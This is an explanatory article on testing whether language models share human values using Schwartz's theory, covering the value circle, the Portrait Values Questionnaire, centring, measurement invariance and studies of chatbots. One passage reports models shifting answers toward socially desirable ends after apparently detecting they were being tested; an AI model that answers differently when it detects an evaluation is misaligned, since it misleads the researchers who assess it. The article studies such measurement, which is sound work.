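# Measuring whether language models share people's basic values with Schwartz's theory

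## Schwartz's theory and how people's values are measured

Schwartz's theory of basic values describes what people consider important in life. Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, published it in 1992 with ten values, and he and his colleagues refined it to include nineteen in 2012. The values form a circle in which neighbouring values are compatible and opposite values conflict. Psychologists measure them mainly with questionnaires. Researchers now also give these questionnaires to language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues.

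A respondent to one of these questionnaires reads a short description of a person, such as someone who finds it important to help those close to her, and rates from 1 to 6 how much that person is "like me". If a schoolteacher gives this description a 5 and a model gives it a 6, the ratings alone don't show that the model cares more about helping than the teacher does. The two may use the scale differently, the item may not measure the same thing in both, and a rating may not predict what either would do when helping requires a sacrifice.

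The teacher and the chatbot may not have answered the same question, because the teacher was describing herself and the chatbot was describing what its company intended. In *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values*, Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues (2024) gave the questionnaire to four chatbots in August 2023. They told each one that its creators had designed it to have a certain personality style, and asked how closely each description matched the style the creators wanted.

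Tests of this kind share some terms. The prompt is the text that the tester gives the model. A run is one complete administration of a test. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues did ten runs for each chatbot and averaged the results, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Temperature is the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and the researchers left it at the commercial products' settings. An instruction-tuned model is one that, after learning to predict text, was trained further by its developers to follow instructions and answer as an assistant.

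### What Schwartz means by a value

Schwartz defines a basic value as a broad goal that guides a person's judgement and action across many situations. *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2021) lists seven features that most psychological models of values share. Values are beliefs about which goals matter, and people respond emotionally when something affects their values. Values hold across situations, motivate behaviour with or without the person's awareness, and serve as standards for judging acts, people and events. People rank them in a fairly stable order. The seventh feature, which matters most to the theory, is that values affect behaviour through trade-offs. For example, almost everyone values both safety and adventure, but people differ in which they give up when the two conflict.

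An attitude, unlike a value, is an evaluation of a particular thing, such as a tax or a politician. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* (Hanel, Litzellachner and Maio, 2018) reports that the psychologist Milton Rokeach argued that an earlier survey of values measured attitudes rather than ideal standards of what ought to be. Rokeach instead asked people to rank 36 items as guiding principles in their lives, and Schwartz built on those items.

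A trait is a lasting tendency in how someone behaves, thinks and feels. A person may be untidy by temperament and still think order is important. Sheppard, Bizumic and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, follow a model of personality that puts traits and values in separate layers, so any link between them needs evidence. Values also differ from moral judgements, which concern whether an act is right or wrong. Schwartz's scheme includes pleasure, excitement and wealth as values, and rating them low or high does not make a person morally better or worse.

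### Ten values, and then nineteen

Schwartz derived his list of values from three requirements that every human group has to meet: the biological needs of individuals, the coordination of social life, and the survival and welfare of groups. He first proposed eleven values, but Hanel and colleagues report that spirituality did not emerge as an independent value in the data, which left ten. These ten fall into four regions, called higher-order values. Openness to change is opposite conservation on the circle, and self-enhancement is opposite self-transcendence.

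| Higher-order region | Basic value (1992) | Goal | Values in the refined theory (2012) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | Understanding, tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Universalism–concern, universalism–nature, universalism–tolerance |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | The welfare of people with whom one is in frequent contact | Benevolence–caring, benevolence–dependability |
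| Conservation | Conformity | Restraint of acts that would upset others or break social expectations | Conformity–rules, conformity–interpersonal |
| Conservation | Tradition | Respect for the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion | Tradition, humility (new) |
| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability of society, of relationships and of self | Security–societal, security–personal |
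| Self-enhancement | Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Power–dominance, power–resources, face (new) |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Personal success by social standards | Achievement |
| Between self-enhancement and openness to change | Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Hedonism |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Stimulation |
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Self-direction–thought, self-direction–action |

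The two new values, face and humility, each lie on a border between other values. Face is the wish to maintain one's public image and avoid humiliation. It was part of the old definition of power but lies next to security. Humility is the recognition of one's own insignificance in the larger scheme of things. It came from questionnaire items that had been counted towards tradition even though they didn't fit its definition, and it lies between conservation and self-transcendence.

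Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, made these divisions partly to fix a measurement problem. The older scales covered each broad value with deliberately varied items, which tend not to correlate well with one another. Narrower values allow more uniform items. The researchers asked whether each definition contained more than one goal, then checked their answers against maps of the items from 344 samples in 83 countries and against four earlier statistical studies.

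Some of the divisions are clearly useful. In Italy, Spain and Germany, people who valued the security of society tended to expect harm from immigration, but the value they put on their own personal security did not predict that view. A single security score would have hidden this difference. Other divisions have weaker support. Schwartz and colleagues found little evidence for benevolence–dependability as a separate value and only limited support for universalism–tolerance, but kept both so that they could be tested with a new instrument. They also found that the position of health items relative to other values varied between countries, and left health off the list.

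Researchers can divide the circle into nineteen values or another number, depending on their purpose. Schwartz compares it to the colour circle, which can be divided into few or many colours. A study that reports ten values and one that reports nineteen may therefore describe the same answers at different levels of detail.

### The value circle

Suppose an employee tries her own method after her manager tells her to follow the usual procedure. She acts on self-direction, and also on stimulation if the new method is a small adventure, but she goes against conformity. Following the procedure would have served conformity, and perhaps tradition and security too. A single act can usually serve neighbouring values on the circle together, but usually not opposite ones. Schwartz (2022) writes that people everywhere experience the two large conflicts, openness to change against conservation and self-transcendence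 against self-enhancement.

Two further principles shape the order. First, values on one side of the circle concern outcomes for oneself (hedonism, power), and those on the other side concern outcomes for other people or for institutions (tradition, benevolence). Second, some values, such as security and power, protect the self against threat, whereas universalism and self-direction express growth and matter more when people are free of anxiety.

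Researchers use multidimensional scaling to check whether people's ratings of values form the circle. This technique produces a map that places values close together if the same people tend to rate them high, and far apart if they seldom go together. The theory specifies the order of values around the circle but not the distances between them, so a value may not conflict most with the one drawn directly opposite it. These conflicts are also only tendencies across people and acts. Someone can prize both tradition and independence, following tradition in family life and acting independently at work.

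This pattern of correlations is the value structure. It differs from the value hierarchy, which ranks the values by importance. Two people with reversed hierarchies can both fit the same circle, with one putting openness values first and the other conservation values. Researchers can get a hierarchy from one person's answers, but they need many respondents who differ from one another to find the structure. This matters for language models because ten runs of one chatbot can't be treated as answers from ten different people.

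### The questionnaires

The oldest instrument is the Schwartz Value Survey. It lists 56 or 57 abstract values, such as "social justice" or "an exciting life", each with a short explanation. Respondents rate each value as a guiding principle in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my principles) to 7 (of supreme importance). The task is demanding, and the survey worked less well with adolescents and people with little schooling. Critics also objected that it was too direct and abstract.

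Schwartz then developed the Portrait Values Questionnaire, or PVQ, which replaces abstract nouns with descriptions of people. One portrait for self-direction begins: "Thinking up new ideas and being creative is important to him". The PVQ exists in several lengths. The 40-item form measures the ten original values. The 21-item form, which the European Social Survey carries, is short enough for a general poll, but analysts could separate only seven values with it and had to merge neighbouring pairs. The current 57-item form, the PVQ-RR, has three portraits for each of the nineteen values. Its portraits are single sentences, because in the older two-sentence items a respondent could agree with one half and not the other. (The two sample portraits that Hadar-Shoval and colleagues print have two sentences each and match the 40-item form, although they name the PVQ-RR as their instrument, which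 leaves some doubt about the exact wording the chatbots received.)

The portraits are deliberately indirect. They never mention the word "values", because many people have never put their values into words but are used to comparing themselves with others. Respondents judge how similar the described person is to them, not how similar they are to that person. According to Schwartz and Cieciuch, this wording keeps attention on the little that the portrait contains, which is what the described person finds important, while the reverse would encourage respondents to think about their own looks, job or temperament.

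On the six-point response scale, ratings of 1 and 2 express unlikeness, while ratings from 3 ("a little like me") to 6 ("very much like me") express likeness. More options express likeness because people regard most values as desirable and rarely reject one outright, so respondents need finer distinctions at the upper end, where most answers fall. As a result, a respondent who agrees mildly with every value out of politeness will have a high average.

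Best-worst scaling avoids the crowding because respondents cannot rate every value high. They see small sets of values and pick the most and the least important in each, and the researcher works out the order from many such choices. Lee, Soutar and Louviere built a survey of Schwartz's values this way in 2008. The method measures only relative importance, so it cannot show whether a respondent cares about all the values or none of them.

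### Centring

Users of the rating questionnaires deal with the crowding after the fact, by centring. A respondent's centred score for a value is the mean rating for that value minus the same respondent's mean rating over all items:

centred score = mean rating for the value − mean rating over all items

For example, a person might rate benevolence 5.0 with an overall mean of 4.0, while a model might rate it 6.0 with an overall mean of 5.5. The model's rating is higher, but the person's is further above their own mean, by 1.0 compared with 0.5.

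| | Benevolence, raw | Overall mean | Benevolence, centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 5.0 | 4.0 | +1.0 |
| Model | 6.0 | 5.5 | +0.5 |

A raw score measures how strongly a respondent endorses a value, and a centred score measures how far that value stands above the respondent's others. A model can therefore have a higher raw score for benevolence than a person but a lower centred score. Schwartz's theory is about priorities, so the centred score is usually the relevant one. *Value priorities and value conflicts in patients with mental disorders*, which used the 21-item form in German, gives the standard reason for centring, which is that it removes individual habits in using the scale and leaves the relative importance of the values.

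Centring also removes information. With three items for every value, a respondent's nineteen centred scores always add up to zero, so one value can rise only if another falls. Someone who marks 6 throughout and someone who marks 2 throughout both score zero on every value. Because the scale stops at 6, the model in the example cannot score above +0.5 on any value, whereas the person could reach +2.0. The model has already given benevolence the highest rating. When a respondent agrees with nearly everything, a small centred score may reflect the end of the scale rather than a weak priority.

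### The order that most people share

People differ widely in their values, yet the average order of importance is much the same in most countries. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, found this using the Schwartz Value Survey. They compared representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations with about 14,000 schoolteachers from 56 nations and about 19,000 students from 54. The means below are on the −1 to 7 scale, adjusted so that each sample's overall mean is 4.00, so they aren't directly comparable with PVQ scores.

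| Value | 13 national samples | Teachers | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 4.72 | 4.68 | 4.59 |
| Self-direction | 4.42 | 4.45 | 4.58 |
| Universalism | 4.42 | 4.41 | 4.25 |
| Security | 4.38 | 4.25 | 3.99 |
| Conformity | 4.19 | 4.17 | 3.98 |
| Achievement | 3.85 | 3.85 | 4.02 |
| Hedonism | 3.73 | 3.41 | 3.82 |
| Stimulation | 3.08 | 2.92 | 3.43 |
| Tradition | 2.85 | 3.02 | 2.73 |
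| Power | 2.35 | 2.38 | 2.39 |

The ratings from each national sample had an average correlation of .92 with the mean of the other samples (1 would be perfect agreement). The lowest correlation was .80, for Chile. The order of the values does not seem to depend on the particular items. Schwartz and Bardi randomly split the items into two halves twenty times, and the results from the two halves had a mean correlation of .82.

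Schwartz and Bardi explain the order of values by what groups need to function. Benevolence comes first because life in families and other close groups depends on cooperation. Self-direction motivates people to work and solve problems without setting people against each other. Power comes last because people who pursue it often harm others. They offer this explanation tentatively, and their data do not test it.

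The shared hierarchy is a strong tendency, but it has exceptions. Black African teachers and students put conformity first and gave self-direction unusually little importance, as did students in Fiji and the Philippines. The African samples agreed closely with one another, which suggests that the pattern is not just noise, although Schwartz and Bardi acknowledge that several of these samples gave unreliable data. They suggest that large households with little privacy make conformity more useful and self-direction more disruptive.

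If nearly every group puts benevolence at the top and power at the bottom, finding that order in one more group reveals almost nothing about it. American students in the 2001 data ranked benevolence first, but this wasn't a sign of unusual concern for others. Their benevolence was only slightly above the student average, while their universalism was 1.7 standard deviations below it and their achievement 1.7 above. A model that ranks benevolence first and power last also needs to be compared with the norm.

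To show that people do more than merely claim to hold respectable values, Schwartz and Bardi cite studies from some twenty countries that linked value ratings to voting, choice of university subject, consumer purchases, cooperation and other behaviour. Hanel and colleagues later set out to compare seven value measures but found only three reliable enough to analyse. They concluded that, of these, the PVQ-RR best predicted prosocial behaviour, environmental behaviour and mental health. Their sample was 236 psychology students at one British university, 212 of them women, so the ranking may not hold for other groups.

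### The norms from 49 groups, and their limits

Most studies of language models take their human benchmark from Schwartz and Cieciuch, who collected PVQ-RR answers from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups between 2017 and 2020, using 32 language versions of the questionnaire. For each of the nineteen values, they report the median of the groups' centred means and the range that covers the middle half of the groups.

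Across the groups, multidimensional scaling reproduced the predicted order of all nineteen values around the circle. Reliability varied more between values. Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when answers to items meant to measure the same thing agree more closely, passed the modest threshold of .60 for fifteen values in the vast majority of groups and for two more in most groups, but the other two values did worse. Each value is measured with only three items, so a problem with one item can noticeably affect the score. A difference between a model and people is less trustworthy on the less reliable scales.

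Comparing averages between cultures is a separate problem. For nearly all the values, the same items went together in every group and were tied to their value with similar strength, which allows researchers to compare hierarchies and correlations. Comparing averages also requires scalar invariance, which means that people who hold a value equally strongly give an item the same rating on average, whatever their culture. Schwartz and Cieciuch did not expect to meet this condition with so many groups, and warn that without it comparisons of means can be biased. For the 21-item form, *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* describes earlier studies that failed to establish it even for seven values. Sheppard and colleagues, after reviewing 233 publications, credit that form with partial scalar invariance, but still caution against reading much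 into average differences between cultures on almost any personality measure. Averages are unlikely to be easier to compare between people and a chatbot than between two human cultures.

Researchers in each country recruited their own participants for their own purposes and passed the values data on, so the 49 groups are not a representative sample of humanity either. The average participant was 19 in Costa Rica and Georgia and almost 46 in South Africa. Only two groups, Ghana and South Africa, come from sub-Saharan Africa. They included 890 people in total, and both answered in English. Schwartz and Bardi had found the clearest departure from the shared hierarchy in this region, so the benchmark barely covers the best-known exception to it. Mixed samples suited Schwartz and Cieciuch's test of the structure of values, because a structure that appears across such varied groups is more convincing.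 But the averages are not population estimates, so a model that falls outside their range is outside the range of these particular groups, not necessarily that of whole populations.

Evidence from China on whether values fit Schwartz's circle can vary with the sample and the form of the questionnaire. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviews the earlier work. In one reanalysis, five of six Chinese samples fitted the circle rather poorly. The same researchers then tested 10,652 university students and found that the circle held, though they used the 21-item form and sampled only four universities. Another team, with 2,569 respondents, found that achievement correlated with values far from it on the circle and only weakly with its neighbours.

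Wang and colleagues gave the PVQ-RR to 9,590 people aged 11 to 60, most of them under 21. The values formed roughly the expected circle, with some out of place. Reliability ranged from .47 for humility to .81 for universalism–nature, and was also below .60 for face and benevolence–dependability. Security–societal ranked as the most important value and the two power values as the least important. Power also ranks last in the shared hierarchy. Security ranks lower there than in this sample, although part of that difference may come from ranking nineteen narrow values instead of ten broad ones.

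## What it would mean for a model and people to have the same values

Researchers can mean at least five different things when they report that a model and people have the same values. The model may rank the values in the same order as people do. The gaps between its ratings of different values may be as large as the gaps between people's ratings. Its ratings may correlate with one another as people's do, and so form the same circle of values that Schwartz's theory describes. Many sets of answers from the model may vary as much as answers from different people. The model's ratings may also predict its choices as people's ratings predict theirs. Each claim needs its own statistic, and a model can match people on one but not another.

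### Order and strength

Spearman's rank correlation compares orders. Researchers rank the values in both hierarchies, take the difference d between the two ranks of each value, and calculate

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of values. The result is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, used it to compare six models with the human hierarchy, after centring the models' scores.

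Ranks don't show how far apart values are. In the 49 groups that Schwartz and Cieciuch studied, the median centred scores for self-direction–action and self-direction–thought were almost tied, at 0.597 and 0.582. Tradition and power–resources are also neighbours in the order, but they scored −0.719 and −1.332. Swapping either pair lowers the rank correlation from 1 to about 0.998, even though the first swap would hardly matter and the second would put wealth clearly above tradition.

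Euclidean distance takes the gaps into account. It is the square root of the summed squared differences between two centred profiles:

distance = √Σ(model score − human score)²

The invented profiles below have five values. The first model's scores are double the human ones, the second model rates every value the same, and the third swaps the top two values.

| | Benevolence | Self-direction | Security | Tradition | Power | Rank correlation | Distance |
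|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +0.8 | +0.6 | +0.3 | −0.5 | −1.2 | | |
| Doubled | +1.6 | +1.2 | +0.6 | −1.0 | −2.4 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| Flat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined | 1.67 |
| Swapped | +0.6 | +0.8 | +0.3 | −0.5 | −1.2 | 0.90 | 0.28 |

For the doubled model, the differences from people are 0.8, 0.6, 0.3, −0.5 and −1.2. Their squares add up to 2.78, with power alone contributing 1.44, so the distance is the square root of 2.78, or about 1.67. The doubled model matches people perfectly by rank correlation and the swapped model does slightly worse, but the swapped model is much closer to people by distance.

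The flat model has no priorities, but it is exactly as far from people as the doubled model. Readers therefore need to see the whole profile, because distance alone doesn't show whether a model exaggerates people's priorities or has none. Distance also tends to grow with the number of values, so distances for ten values and nineteen values aren't comparable.

Averaging makes the human profile flatter than most individuals' profiles. If one person scores −2.4 on power and another scores 0, their average is −1.2. The doubled model could resemble an ordinary person with firm priorities, even though it is far from the average. To judge whether 1.67 is large, researchers would need to know how far individuals are from the same average.

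### Structure and spread

Value structure takes more steps to compare. Rozen and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They collected many sets of answers and calculated the correlation of each value with every other, which gave a table of 19 rows and 19 columns.
2. Multidimensional scaling turned this table into a map of 19 points.
3. Such a map has no natural top or left side, because turning it or shifting it leaves the distances between points unchanged. Procrustes alignment therefore turned and shifted the model's map until it lay as close as possible to the human map.
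4. They measured how far each value still was from the same value on the human map, squared these distances and added them up. Identical maps would give zero.

Human groups don't match the circle perfectly either. Schwartz and Cieciuch aligned each group's map with the map of all groups pooled and measured their similarity with Tucker's phi, a coefficient that is 1 when two patterns are the same. They counted values above .90 as a match. All 49 groups matched on the first dimension, but only 40 did on the second, where Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines fell below .85. A model whose map deviates somewhat from the circle may therefore be no further from it than some human groups are.

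The map doesn't show which values people consider most important. If every respondent's score for power rose by two points, the correlations, and therefore the map, would stay the same, but power would no longer be at the bottom of the hierarchy.

Dispersion is the spread of scores between respondents, usually expressed as a standard deviation for each value. Suppose 300 sets of answers from a model all put benevolence at +0.8. They would match the invented human average exactly but would not resemble any human population, because people disagree about how much benevolence matters. A matching standard deviation is weak evidence by itself, since random answers can also produce one. Researchers also need to know whether respondents who differ on one value differ on others as people do.

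To use the spread among individuals as a benchmark, researchers need the individual answers. The published figures for the 49 groups are averages, which vary less than individuals do. For benevolence–caring, the middle half of these averages ran from 0.56 to 0.89.

### The link to action

A model's ratings may match people's but be unrelated to what the model does. To test this, researchers compare ratings with later choices. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) had models rate possible responses to a situation one at a time, then choose between pairs of them. A choice scored 1 if the model picked the response it had rated higher, 0 if it picked the lower one, and 0.5 if the two ratings were equal. The researchers averaged these scores and subtracted 0.5. A result of 0 means the ratings predicted the choices no better than chance, and 0.5 means they predicted every choice.

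This statistic measures whether a model's choices match its own ratings. A model that rated domination above kindness and always chose accordingly would get the maximum score of 0.5. To show that the link between values and action is the same in models as in people, researchers would have to give people the same rating and choice tasks and find a link of similar strength.

A weak correlation between self-reports and behaviour can also come from how models use the rating scale. If every model rates the benevolence items 6, the ratings can't predict any difference in behaviour. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) therefore checks how much of each scale the answers cover, and how many are at its top or bottom, before interpreting the correlations.

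### Why a test validated on people needs validating again

All five comparisons assume that the questionnaire measures values in the model as well as in people. Construct validity is how well a test measures what it claims to measure. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) lists five sources of evidence for it: the content of the items, how respondents arrive at their answers, how the answers relate to each other, how the scores relate to other variables, and the consequences of interpreting the scores in a certain way.

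How a model arrives at its answers is especially uncertain. A person reads a portrait and compares it with herself. A model may do something similar, or it may continue the text the way questionnaires in its training data do. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) treats it as a sign that the model is retrieving familiar text if its answers change when the items are reworded but keep the same meaning.

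The condition for comparing two groups is measurement invariance, which means that the test works the same way in both. Researchers usually test it with a simple model of how a respondent arrives at a rating:

rating = intercept + loading × strength of the value + error

The loading is the amount by which the rating rises when the value is one unit stronger. The intercept, as *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* defines it, is the expected rating from someone who is average on whatever the items measure. Invariance has three levels, and each permits more than the one before:

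- **Configural invariance** means that the same items belong together in both groups. Without it, the three benevolence portraits may not measure one thing in a model, and comparing scores makes no sense.
- **Metric invariance** means that the loadings are also equal. Researchers can then compare how values correlate with each other and with behaviour.
- **Scalar invariance**, which comparisons of averages require, means that the intercepts are equal too.

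Unequal intercepts can greatly distort a comparison of values. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to write with enthusiasm, and the chatbot therefore rates each of the three stimulation portraits one point higher than a person with the same priorities would. Centring removes little of this difference, because three items out of 57 raise the overall mean by only 0.05. The remaining 0.95 points, added to the median profile of the 49 groups, would lift stimulation from thirteenth place to first.

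Even human groups rarely show scalar invariance. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* reports that an earlier version of the 57-item questionnaire reached it across eight countries for ten of the nineteen values, and for all nineteen under a more lenient test that allowed small differences. Schwartz and Cieciuch compared 49 groups and did not find it for any of the four higher-order regions. They concluded that "presenting norms would be misleading" and published their percentiles only to give a sense of the values' relative importance. Studies of models that use these percentiles as norms go beyond what Schwartz and Cieciuch intended.

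Invariance between human groups doesn't imply invariance between people and models, as *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) points out. The direct evidence so far comes mostly from personality tests. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dorner and colleagues, who gave three models a questionnaire on the Big Five, the five broad traits in the most common model of personality. The models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, and their answers did not group into five traits, even where Cronbach's alpha looked acceptable. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) notes that such a failure could mean either that the test is flawed or that the trait works differently in models, if they have it at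 all.

*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) measures how much of the difference between models comes from a habit of answering towards one end of the scale. It uses items worded in opposite directions, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". An anxious person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, while a respondent who favors high numbers agrees with both. Average answers to the two kinds of neuroticism item correlated at −.82 among 20,993 people and +.68 among 56 models. Across the five personality traits, response bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models and 9–16% of the variation between people.

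Meyer and colleagues did not test Schwartz's values, so these results do not carry over to them directly. Centring removes the simplest form of this bias, a lean of equal size on every item, from value profiles, but the bias still affects Cronbach's alpha when it is calculated on raw ratings. In the same experiment, models had alphas of .85 to .96 on questionnaires with few or no reversed items, while their consistency fell to near zero on questionnaires with balanced items. The PVQ-RR has no reversed items, since all its portraits describe people who find something important. A high alpha from a model is therefore poor evidence that the questionnaire measures a value.

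### Who counts as one respondent

Repeated runs of one model can't replace the many different people whose answers researchers use to find the value circle. If a teacher filled in the same form twenty times in one afternoon, the forms would differ a little because of slips and passing doubts, but the correlations between those differences wouldn't show how values are organised across teachers.

At temperature zero, a model may not even make slips. When Rozen and colleagues gave the plain questionnaire to Google's Gemma 2 27B model at this setting, some values received the same score in every run. A score that never varies has no correlation with any other, so they could not draw a map.

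Pooling runs from several models creates a different problem. In a later study of medical dilemmas, *Embedded values-like shape ethical reasoning of large language models*, Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues (2024) ran the PVQ-RR twenty times on each of four chatbots. They reported an alpha of .95 for achievement, compared with an average of .60 in the 49 human groups. The higher alpha doesn't necessarily mean that the chatbots have a clearer idea of achievement than people do. Four respondents who differ from one another, each copied twenty times, can produce a high alpha with very little independent information.

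Researchers can also treat each model as one person, as Meyer and colleagues did with their 56 models. The respondents then really differ from one another, but the panel counted two sizes of the same Llama model as two individuals, and models from one family are less independent than unrelated people. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) notes that factor analysis, the usual way to look for structure in test answers, needs a sample from a population of respondents, and that nobody has clearly defined the population of language models.

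A third choice is to have one model answer in the role of many different people, each described by the researcher. The answers then vary because the descriptions do, so the spread and structure of the scores depend on the list of descriptions as well as the model. A longer or more varied list could change them.

Psychologists have a version of this problem with people. *Between‐ and within‐person structures of value traits and value states* distinguishes four structures, depending on whether researchers compare people or look within one person, and on whether they measure lasting values or the values behind a particular act. *Does the Value Circle Exist Within Persons or Only Across Persons?* tested five samples from Britain, the United States and Iran with a technique that places people and values on one map, and found the circle in individuals' profiles as well as across people. So it is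 reasonable to ask whether a single model rates neighbouring values alike and opposite values differently.

Two study designs avoid treating repeated runs of one model as if they were different people. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) tests whether a model's scores for items on the same value are closer together than they would be by chance. It shuffles the value labels among the items 1,000 times and compares the real grouping with the shuffled ones, so it needs only one respondent. The other design varies the situation. In *Testing the circular structure and importance hierarchy of value states*, Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues recorded the values behind 13,873 everyday acts by 374 people. Researchers could get comparable data from a model by giving it thousands of different situations, but not by repeating the same 57 items thousands of times.

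### What a model's score describes

Even when a model has a high centred score for benevolence in a well-designed test, researchers disagree about what the score is a property of.

Saying that a model shares people's values could mean that it has a stable disposition that shapes its answers across wordings and tasks, as a value does in a person. The best argument for this comes from *Machine individuality* (2026), which analysed 74.9 million ratings of more than 100,000 words by ten models. After separating out what all the models agreed on and each model's general tendency to give high or low numbers, it attributed 16.9% of the variation to individual models' reactions to particular words. A model's reactions on one kind of rating could also be predicted from its reactions on the other thirteen. This shows that models can differ in stable ways that response bias doesn't explain, but it doesn't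 show that any of these differences are values.

If a model's value profile changed whenever researchers reworded the items or switched from ratings to choices, that would be evidence against a stable disposition. Chetvergov and colleagues found that ratings reliably predicted choices in 10 of the 17 model set-ups they could test, but they could not establish that one value profile lay behind ratings, choices and free answers. Even a stable profile wouldn't be enough to show that a model holds those values, because the profile could reflect response bias, which Meyer and colleagues found to be fairly stable within a questionnaire.

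A score could instead reflect how developers have trained a model to describe itself. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* cites work in which models' answers moved by up to 1.2 standard deviations towards the socially desirable end as they saw more items of a personality test, apparently because they had detected that it was a test. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found that the models differed mainly along one dimension. Human ratings of the items linked this dimension to whether an item implies an inner life and, substantially, to how desirable the answer sounds. This explanation would be less plausible if self-ratings predicted what a model does in situations where no option sounds better than another.

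Rozen and colleagues come closest to a third account, in which the score belongs to a character that the model is simulating. With the plain questionnaire, their models gave either nearly identical answers or inconsistent ones, and they concluded that a model can't be treated as an individual with a coherent set of priorities. When the prompt described a person who held one value important, scores also rose for neighbouring values and fell for distant ones, though the prompt mentioned neither. The model had evidently learned how values go together in people and could apply this to the person described. If some tendency persisted under every description, for example low ratings for power even when the model played a tyrant, the character alone could not explain the scores.

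Hadar-Shoval and colleagues make the most modest claim. They write of "value-like constructs" and treat a high score as a tendency in a model's output, using Schwartz's theory as an analogy. This lets them describe what a model produces without first deciding whether it can want anything. But the analogy is useful only if items for the same value correlate in the model's answers. If they did not, "benevolence" would be a poor name for anything in those answers, and categories derived from models' own answers might describe them better.

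## Giving models the questionnaire written for people

The simplest way to get a value profile from a model is to give it a questionnaire meant for people, score the answers by the usual rules and compare the scores with people's. Researchers were doing this before ChatGPT appeared.

### Early tests

Miotto, Rossberg and Kleinberg (2022), in *Who is GPT-3?*, gave the 21-item form to GPT-3, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. They put each portrait in a separate prompt and asked how much the person was "like you". They collected 100 answers per item at each of ten temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0, and one per item at temperature zero. GPT-3's averages were higher than people's for all ten values. At temperature 0.1, it scored the maximum of 6.0 on six values, including both benevolence and power, with no variation.

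These high scores may have had little to do with values. On this form 1 means "very much like me", and researchers reverse the numbers afterwards, so a score of 6.0 means that GPT-3 answered 1 every time. A model that tended to pick the number 1, or the first option in a list, would get the same result. As the temperature rose and the answers became more random, the score for power fell to 4.57. It is also unclear whom "you" referred to, since GPT-3 gave ages from 13 to 75 when the researchers asked how old it was. Miotto and colleagues report that GPT-3's values resembled those of human samples once they gave it a memory of its responses. However, some columns in their table of human averages appear to be in the wrong place, because the table puts security last and stimulation more than a point higher, the reverse of the usual order.

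Fischer, Luczak-Roesch and Karl (2023), in *What does ChatGPT return about human values?*, asked ChatGPT to elaborate on each of the PVQ-RR's 57 portraits five times, then counted the words in its 285 replies that appear in a dictionary of value terms. Replies to the portraits for a given value always contained more words for that value than for any other. Across all replies, universalism words were the most common (1,385) and tradition words the least common (322). But nine portraits concern universalism and only three concern tradition, which explains at least part of this gap.

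Fischer and colleagues found little evidence of bias. ChatGPT could write about whichever value a prompt contained, but they never asked it to rate anything, so their test doesn't show which values it would put first. Rozen and colleagues also cite an exploratory study of ChatGPT's values by Caroline Lindahl and Helin Saeid from the same year.

### Four chatbots and the human midpoint

Hadar-Shoval and colleagues made a much fuller comparison in August 2023. They tested Google's Bard, Anthropic's Claude 2, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They compared each chatbot's centred scores for the nineteen values with the human midpoint, the median of the averages from Schwartz and Cieciuch's 49 groups.

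| Value | Chatbots compared with the human midpoint |
|---|---|
| Universalism | Higher in all four |
| Self-direction | Higher in three, but not in GPT-3.5 |
| Achievement, face and power | Lower in all four |
| Security | Lower in three; GPT-3.5 was the exception for the security of society |
| Benevolence and conformity | Higher in some, lower in others |

In their abstract, Hadar-Shoval and colleagues extend the findings on self-direction and security to all four chatbots, which is slightly more than their results support.

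The study tested each difference between a chatbot's average score and the human midpoint with a t-test, which divides the difference by the uncertainty of the chatbot's average. This uncertainty may be tiny because ten runs of one chatbot can be very similar. If a chatbot's ten scores for a value have a standard deviation of 0.1, a difference of only 0.1 points gives a t value of about 3.2, above the study's significance threshold of 2.53. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the same difference gives a t value of only about 0.6. The paper's main chart shows t values rather than differences in points, so its darkest squares may mark the answers that varied least between runs instead of the largest differences from people.

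A chatbot can also differ significantly from the midpoint and still have an ordinary score for a human group, since half of the groups lie above the midpoint and half below. To show that a chatbot's profile is unlike people's, researchers would need to show that it falls outside the range of the groups or, better, that few individuals have a similar profile.

### Did the questionnaire measure values?

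Hadar-Shoval and colleagues conclude that the PVQ-RR reliably and validly measured "value-like constructs" in the chatbots, but their evidence is weak at several points.

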